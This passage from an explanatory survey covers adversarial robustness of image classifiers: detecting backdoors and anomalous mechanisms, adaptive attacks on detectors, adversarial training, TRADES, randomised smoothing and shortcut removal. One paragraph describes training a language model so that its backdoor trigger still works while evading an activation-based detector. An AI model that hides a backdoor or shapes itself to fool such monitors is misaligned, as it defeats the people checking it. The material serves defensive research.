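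The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer. One detector, which looked for activations in sparsely populated regions, had an AUROC of 0.841 for Mistral on questions where both rules agreed and 0.807 where they disagreed. So it could flag a suspicious process even when the answer alone would not reveal it. But it may have recognised the model's response to the names instead of the faulty reasoning. An earlier version of the test used only two names, and when Johnston and colleagues added more, most tasks became harder for the detectors, some much harder.

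Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use losses instead of activations. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record the loss on each input after each change. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose the loss on a trusted picture of an aeroplane is 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 under four sets of weights. Another ordinary aeroplane picture might have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, a correlation of 1. A picture that the network labels "aeroplane" because of a planted trigger might have losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, a correlation of 0. A low correlation with the trusted pictures suggests that the network reached its prediction in an unusual way. The method needs no labels for new inputs, because it uses the network's own prediction as the label when computing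 the loss.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoored image classifiers. They used a rating that gives 0.5 to a defence that does nothing and 1 to one that stops the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. With triggers in 5% of the training pictures, their method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. With triggers in 0.1%, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the rejection threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender who had never seen the trigger couldn't do. The method also takes much more computation than checking activations, so they suggest using it to confirm cases flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

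The evidence on adversarial pictures is preliminary. In a plot of loss correlations for one CIFAR-10 network, pictures altered by PGD formed groups separate from the clean pictures of the same class. They may not always separate this way. A backdoor adds a mechanism that ordinary pictures don't use, but if Ilyas and colleagues are right, an adversarial perturbation can work through patterns that the network also uses to classify ordinary pictures. The network would then reach a wrong answer through its normal process.

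A shortcut can escape detection for a similar reason. If most of the trusted cat images have red patches, relying on the patch is normal for that network, and a detector should find nothing unusual. The developer must therefore know that the network handled the trusted examples properly, which correct labels alone don't show.

### Attacks on the detector

Someone who can alter the picture can also try to make it look normal. An adaptive attack includes the detector in its search:

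$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The tester raises $\lambda$ if the detector still rejects the picture and lowers it if the classifier returns to the right answer. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published detectors of adversarial pictures with attacks that took the detectors into account. A detector's success against ordinary PGD is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an adversary who knows about the detector.

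No one has yet run such a test on CANARY, and Shin and Kim leave adversarial settings to future work. The share $s_r$ changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. To avoid gradient masking, the attack should use the distance itself, which changes smoothly. A tester could start with the attack by Sabour and colleagues, which made one picture's representation closely match that of a picture from another class. CANARY uses only the penultimate layer, so a good match there could make the picture look typical of the wrong class.

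An adversary who controls training can hide a backdoor in the same way. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with an extra penalty whenever its activations for triggered and ordinary prompts were easy to separate. The trigger still worked every time. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.660, compared with 0.943 on a simple backdoor trained without the penalty, although another activation-based detector still reached 0.910. Their own method scored 1.000, but the penalty targeted activations, not the loss correlations their method uses. An equivalent test of their method would train the model so that its losses on triggered and trusted prompts respond alike to changes in the weights.

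In such tests, an altered picture counts as a success for the defence if the network classifies it correctly or the detector rejects it. A detector that rejects everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so testers also need to report what share of the network's correct predictions on clean pictures the system accepts. They should treat rejection as harmful if an adversary could gain from it, for example by flooding the radiologists with scans to check.

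The threshold also has to account for how common adversarial pictures are likely to be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are adversarial, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It flags 90 adversarial pictures and 495 ordinary ones, so about 85% of the pictures sent for review are false alarms.

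## Training for robustness and its cost in accuracy

Sending doubtful scans to a radiologist does not reduce the network's own errors. Retraining or redesigning the network can make it more accurate on changed images, but the method has to suit the type of error.

| Failure | Remedy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary makes small changes to many pixels. | Adversarial training | The network trains on the most damaging changes that an attack can find. |
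| The object or camera moves or turns. | Anti-aliased or equivariant architecture | The design makes activations respond to movement in a predictable way. |
| The network relies on a shortcut. | Reweighting or last-layer retraining | Pictures in which the cue points to the wrong label count for more. |

The cost in clean accuracy is best documented for adversarial training.

### Adversarial training

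Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low after an adversary has changed each picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

To approximate the inner maximum, the training program runs a short PGD attack on the current network for each batch of pictures. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

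A widely used variant, TRADES, gives the developer control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits robust error into natural error, the share of clean pictures that the network misclassifies, and boundary error, the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the boundary to another label. The usual TRADES loss has a term for each:

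$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two lists of label probabilities are. A larger β gives more weight to keeping the output stable.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) compared these methods under a ten-step PGD attack, with l-infinity budgets of 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for a subset of ImageNet classes.

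| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a natural error of about 16% and a boundary error of about 40%. TRADES with β = 6 reduced the boundary error to about 36% and the natural error by one point. The drop in clean accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the larger of two networks lost no clean accuracy under TRADES and classified 98.7% of the attacked digits correctly.

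The stability term in TRADES doesn't use the correct label. If the network classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, the term encourages it to classify the altered picture as a dog too. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this weakness and a later method, MART, that treats correctly classified and misclassified pictures differently.

### When single-step training collapses

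Replacing the ten-step attack with a single gradient step makes training much faster, but the network can suddenly lose almost all its robustness, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports one run with a perturbation budget of 16/255 in which this happened during the ninth pass through the training data.

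The main sign is that accuracy under the single-step attack stays high, or even rises, while accuracy under PGD falls towards zero. The training loss doesn't show this drop because it measures only the single-step attack. That attack usually lands near the edge of the allowed range, so the network can learn to answer correctly there and still be wrong at points between the original input and the edge, which PGD reaches with smaller steps. Lin calls these solutions pseudo-robust shortcuts.

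Another sign is a rise in the number of training perturbations that fail to mislead the network. Training on these distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and this feedback may explain why the collapse is so sudden. Lin prevents the collapse in one method by penalising such perturbations and in another by perturbing the weights during training. A simpler precaution is to measure accuracy under PGD on a few hundred held-out images after every epoch and, if it drops sharply, restore the last weights from before the drop.

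### Randomised smoothing

A network that withstands every attack tried so far may still fail under a better one. Randomised smoothing instead provides a proof of robustness. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label.

Suppose the network would label a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies "cat". An adversary who adds δ to the picture moves the centre of the noise, but if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds of noisy copies mostly overlap, so the share can't change much. In the worst case, the probit of the share falls by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as the share stays above one half, where the probit is zero. The answer therefore can't change within an l2 radius of

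$$R = \sigma \times \text{probit}(p)$$

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. At the same σ, $p$ must be about 0.977 to cover RobustBench's l2 budget of 0.5.

A tester can only estimate $p$ by sampling, which limits the radius. If the tester samples 100,000 noisy copies and the network labels all of them "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is above 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ. This limit makes l-infinity budgets hard to certify. A CIFAR-10 perturbation within the usual 8/255 can have an l2 norm of 1.74, which is seven times σ when σ is 0.25. Raising σ to 0.5 would make the maximum radius large enough, but noise that strong hides much of a small image, so the network makes more mistakes. The proof covers only the voting system,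 not the network inside it, and each certified answer takes thousands of passes through the network.

A 1-Lipschitz network avoids the sampling. Its design guarantees that its logit vector moves no farther than the input does in l2 distance, so the lead of one logit over another shrinks by at most √2 times the distance the input moves. With logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", no perturbation with an l2 norm below 1.41 can change the prediction. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses the accuracy certified in this way as a conservative stand-in for robust accuracy.

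### Why robustness can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In one version, each input has 901 features and a label of +1 for "cat" or −1 for "dog". One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and otherwise has the opposite sign. The other 900 features are weak. Each is normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a variance of 1, so its sign matches the label only 54% of the time.

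Averaging the weak features makes them very informative. For a cat, the average has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or 0.033. An adversary with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 can lower every weak feature by 0.2, which moves the mean to −0.1. The chance that the average still has the right sign is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clean:} &\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.033}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\% \\
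\text{attacked:} &\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1-0.2}{0.033}\right)=\Phi(-3)\approx 0.1\%
\end{aligned}
$$

The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

No other way of combining the features avoids the problem. After the attack, a cat's weak features have the same distribution as a dog's, so an altered cat with the correct strong feature looks the same as an unaltered dog with the wrong one. Only 5% of unaltered dogs look like this, compared with 95% of altered cats. If the classifier is right about 99% of unaltered dogs, it can answer "cat" for at most 1% of them, which is a fifth of the dogs with this appearance. It then also answers "cat" for at most a fifth of the altered cats that look the same, or 19% of all altered cats.

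Tsipras and colleagues prove the general limit. If clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

where δ is now the clean error rate and $p$ the reliability of the strong feature. A clean accuracy of 96% therefore allows a robust accuracy of at most 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

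Their experiments on real images show a similar cost, but only with enough training data. When there were few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images, most clearly on MNIST. This benefit shrank as the training set grew, and networks with standard training became more accurate on clean images than adversarially trained ones.

### Whether real pictures force the trade-off

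Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification, because classes in real datasets are far apart. In CIFAR-10, the smallest l-infinity distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220, seven times the usual perturbation limit. Of their four datasets, photographs of house numbers had the lowest ratio of distance to limit, about three, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

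If every possible cat picture is at least $2r$ from every possible dog picture, there is provably a classifier that is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than $r$. It gives each input the label of the nearest possible cat or dog picture. A cat picture changed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from the original and more than $r$ from every dog picture, so it is still labeled a cat.

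The proof requires this separation for every picture that a class could contain, but the measurements cover only the pictures in a dataset. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the task with 901 features, the closest cat and dog would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, which is 15 times the adversary's budget. That sample would also look well separated, even though the trade-off in the task is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution, but they consider the assumption of separation realistic.

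*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in such a task are not proper adversarial examples. An input with a cat's strong feature and 900 typical dog features is much more likely to be a dog under the original distribution, so the correct answer has arguably changed. On this view, the task shows a conflict between accuracy and the unreasonable demand that a classifier still answer "cat".

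The best evidence against a fixed trade-off is that some changes to training raise both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training. On the house numbers, this raised the accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES gained less, and plain adversarial training gained clean accuracy but no robust accuracy.

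Poor generalisation is a large part of the difficulty. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Yang and colleagues' comparison withstood the attack on 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of test pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* likewise concludes that the problem is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is important. Current networks may therefore be well below any inherent limit, but the size of that limit is unknown.

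### The measured cost

Papers on robust training usually report the clean accuracy of the defended network but not that of an ordinarily trained one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The "matched gap" below is the average clean accuracy of the defended models minus that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a similar architecture.

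| Test | Models | Matched gap in points | Exact matches only | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | 75.1% | 44.8% |

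Robust training lowers clean accuracy about twice as much on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the l-infinity budget has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model of any design.

The matched gaps are approximate. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related architecture because no ordinary accuracy was available for the exact one. For example, Bunzel matches the very large WideResNet-70-16 to the smaller WideResNet-40-8. More than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity budget also trained on extra data, so an ordinary network trained on the same data might lead by more. According to one figure caption in the paper, every robust CIFAR-10 model has clean accuracy below 64%, but the paper's tables give an average of 87.5%, which is consistent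 with the individual results.

Combining classifiers can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robust training. MixedNUTS, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the highest clean accuracy of the 98 models, at 95.2%.

As of July 2026, the newest model in RobustBench was from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. Habibi and colleagues' 2026 oscillator network doesn't hold the record, because transferred perturbations cut its accuracy to about 71%.

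### How high robust accuracy could go

Much of the recent progress has come from more computation and more training pictures, most of them produced by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this could continue on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted a formula for the loss. For generated pictures of perfect quality, it is

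$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, so this β is not the one in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ stays constant.

The formula led to a better balance between network size and data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, using the same computation, was about one percentage point more robust. The largest network, trained on 500 million pictures, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures. But the fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, and getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

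The researchers examined the 2,629 altered pictures that their network misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

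The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is suggestive but not strong evidence. The extrapolation goes about a billion times beyond the largest training run, uses one family of architectures and assumes that training methods don't improve. The attacks also targeted the network, not the human raters.

The invalid pictures also matter for the dispute about separation. CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are at least 0.2 apart, yet in about 7% of the test pictures, a change of 0.03 hid the original class or made the picture look like another class. Distances between pictures in a dataset are therefore a poor guide to how much a picture can change before its correct label changes.

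### Amplifying and attenuating activations

A cheaper approach adds a small module to a network. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, describe one called A3, which rescales the activations in a late layer. The module first computes a mask that selects some of the layer's channels. If $s_1$ is the total size of the activations and $s_2$ the total in the selected channels, the scaling factor is

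$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

In attenuation mode, the module multiplies selected channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$. In amplification mode, it multiplies selected channels by $1+f$ and the others by $2-f$. With $s_1$ = 1,000 and $s_2$ = 100, $f$ is 0.67, so attenuation reduces the selected channels to 33% of their size and the others to 67%, while amplification raises them to 167% and 133%, respectively.

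Training uses both modes, attenuation and amplification. One extra loss penalises the network if its error on an attacked picture is larger with attenuation than with amplification. Another pulls the attenuated logits for clean and attacked pictures together and pushes them away from the amplified ones. After training, the network classifies new pictures using only attenuation.

The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, depend heavily on the attack:

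| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |

The gain over plain adversarial training shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. The last two rows isolate the module's effect in the finished network, which is 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain that remains under AutoAttack therefore comes from the changed training, and the module itself mainly makes the PGD search less effective.

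Gonçalves and colleagues ran the usual checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell as they increased the attack steps and the perturbation budget, and Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks. Passing these checks doesn't rule out masking, and the researchers report no attack designed for A3. A tester could start PGD from perturbations found with the module switched off, or hold the scaling factor fixed when computing gradients. The formula for the mask also includes random draws, and if these stay on during testing, the attack should average its gradients over many runs. Any of these tests could reduce the 3-point gain further.

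### Architectures for movement and rotation

For movement, a developer can change the subsampling that causes the failure. Anti-aliasing, as Zhang proposed in 2019, splits max-pooling with a step of two into three steps, shown here for the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1:

1. Take the larger value of each neighbouring pair at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. Blur the result by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.
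3. Keep every other value.

The output is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the row shifts by one place and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 afterward. The average is 0.75 both times, whereas it doubled under ordinary max-pooling. Zhang also found that anti-aliasing raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, so this kind of robustness need not reduce accuracy.

Rotation needs a different design. In a network that is equivariant to quarter-turns, each filter scans the picture in four orientations. If a filter's strongest responses to the cat's ear are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, a quarter-turn of the picture only reorders them, and a later layer that keeps only the largest still receives 0.9. The network doesn't have to learn this from rotated examples.

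The guarantee is exact only for turns that map the pixel grid onto itself. A 20-degree rotation requires interpolation, so the guarantee holds only approximately. Neither design helps the network recognise a bus from below. Discarding orientation can also remove information that the task needs, such as the difference between a handwritten 6 and 9. For ranges that no built-in symmetry covers, the developer still has to train on transformed pictures, preferably by trying several versions of each original and using the one on which the network performs worst, as Engstrom and colleagues did.

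### Retraining against shortcuts

On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird, reweighting makes the four combinations of bird and background count equally. Each of the 56 training pictures of a waterbird on land then has about 21 times the average weight, and the background no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. However, a large network can memorise these 56 pictures and still use the background to classify new ones.

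Group distributionally robust training instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\big]$$

The objective has the same form as in adversarial training, except that the maximum is over groups of pictures rather than over changes to each picture. It requires group labels for the training data. *Just Train Twice* avoids this by training a first network, finding the pictures it misclassifies and giving them more weight when training a second one. Many of these should be ones where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, although some may be mislabeled.

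Last-layer retraining keeps every layer except the output layer. It relies on the penultimate layer representing both the bird and the background. The developer collects a small set of pictures in which the background doesn't predict the label and fits new output weights to it. If the old score gave a bird feature a weight of 0.5 and a background feature a weight of 2, the new weights might be 1 and close to 0. This is fast, but it fails if the earlier layers never learned to represent the bird.

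Removing a shortcut can also lower clean accuracy, because the cue helps on data like the training data. Suppose a Waterbirds network is 97% accurate on the training mix and 79.5% accurate on an even mix, and retraining makes it 93% accurate on pictures with either kind of background. Accuracy then falls by 4 points on the training mix and rises by 13.5 points on the even mix. The developer should choose between the original and retrained networks based on the mix they expect in use.

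### How far robustness carries over

Robustness to one set of changes is guaranteed to carry over to another only if the first set contains the second. For 32×32 colour pictures, a network that withstands every l2 change up to 1.74 also withstands every l-infinity change up to 8/255. But withstanding every l-infinity change up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to l2 changes up to 0.031, because an l2 change can be concentrated in a single colour value. An l2 change of 0.5, for example, can move one value by about 16 times 8/255.

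In practice, training against attacks in one norm usually gives some robustness to attacks in other norms. Ismalej and colleagues found that training small MNIST networks on FGSM gave most of the protection against an l2 attack that training on the l2 attack itself did, but they used single-step attacks on a simple task. Against a wider range of attacks, worst-case accuracy can still be below random guessing, as in the comparison Talluri describes.

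In 2019, Dong Yin, Raphael Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy under corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, such as noise, but reduced it under those that mainly affect broad patterns, such as fog and contrast. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against small pixel changes does little to protect accuracy when images are rotated or moved.

Adversarial training may even strengthen a network's reliance on a shortcut. In the task with 901 features, it makes the classifier ignore the weak features and rely on the strong one. If the strong feature is a red patch, too large and bright for the allowed perturbation to hide, the network becomes more robust to the adversary and more dependent on the patch. A developer who expects several kinds of change therefore has to train on all of them, for example by using the worse of a pixel perturbation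 and a rotation for each picture, and measure accuracy under each one separately.
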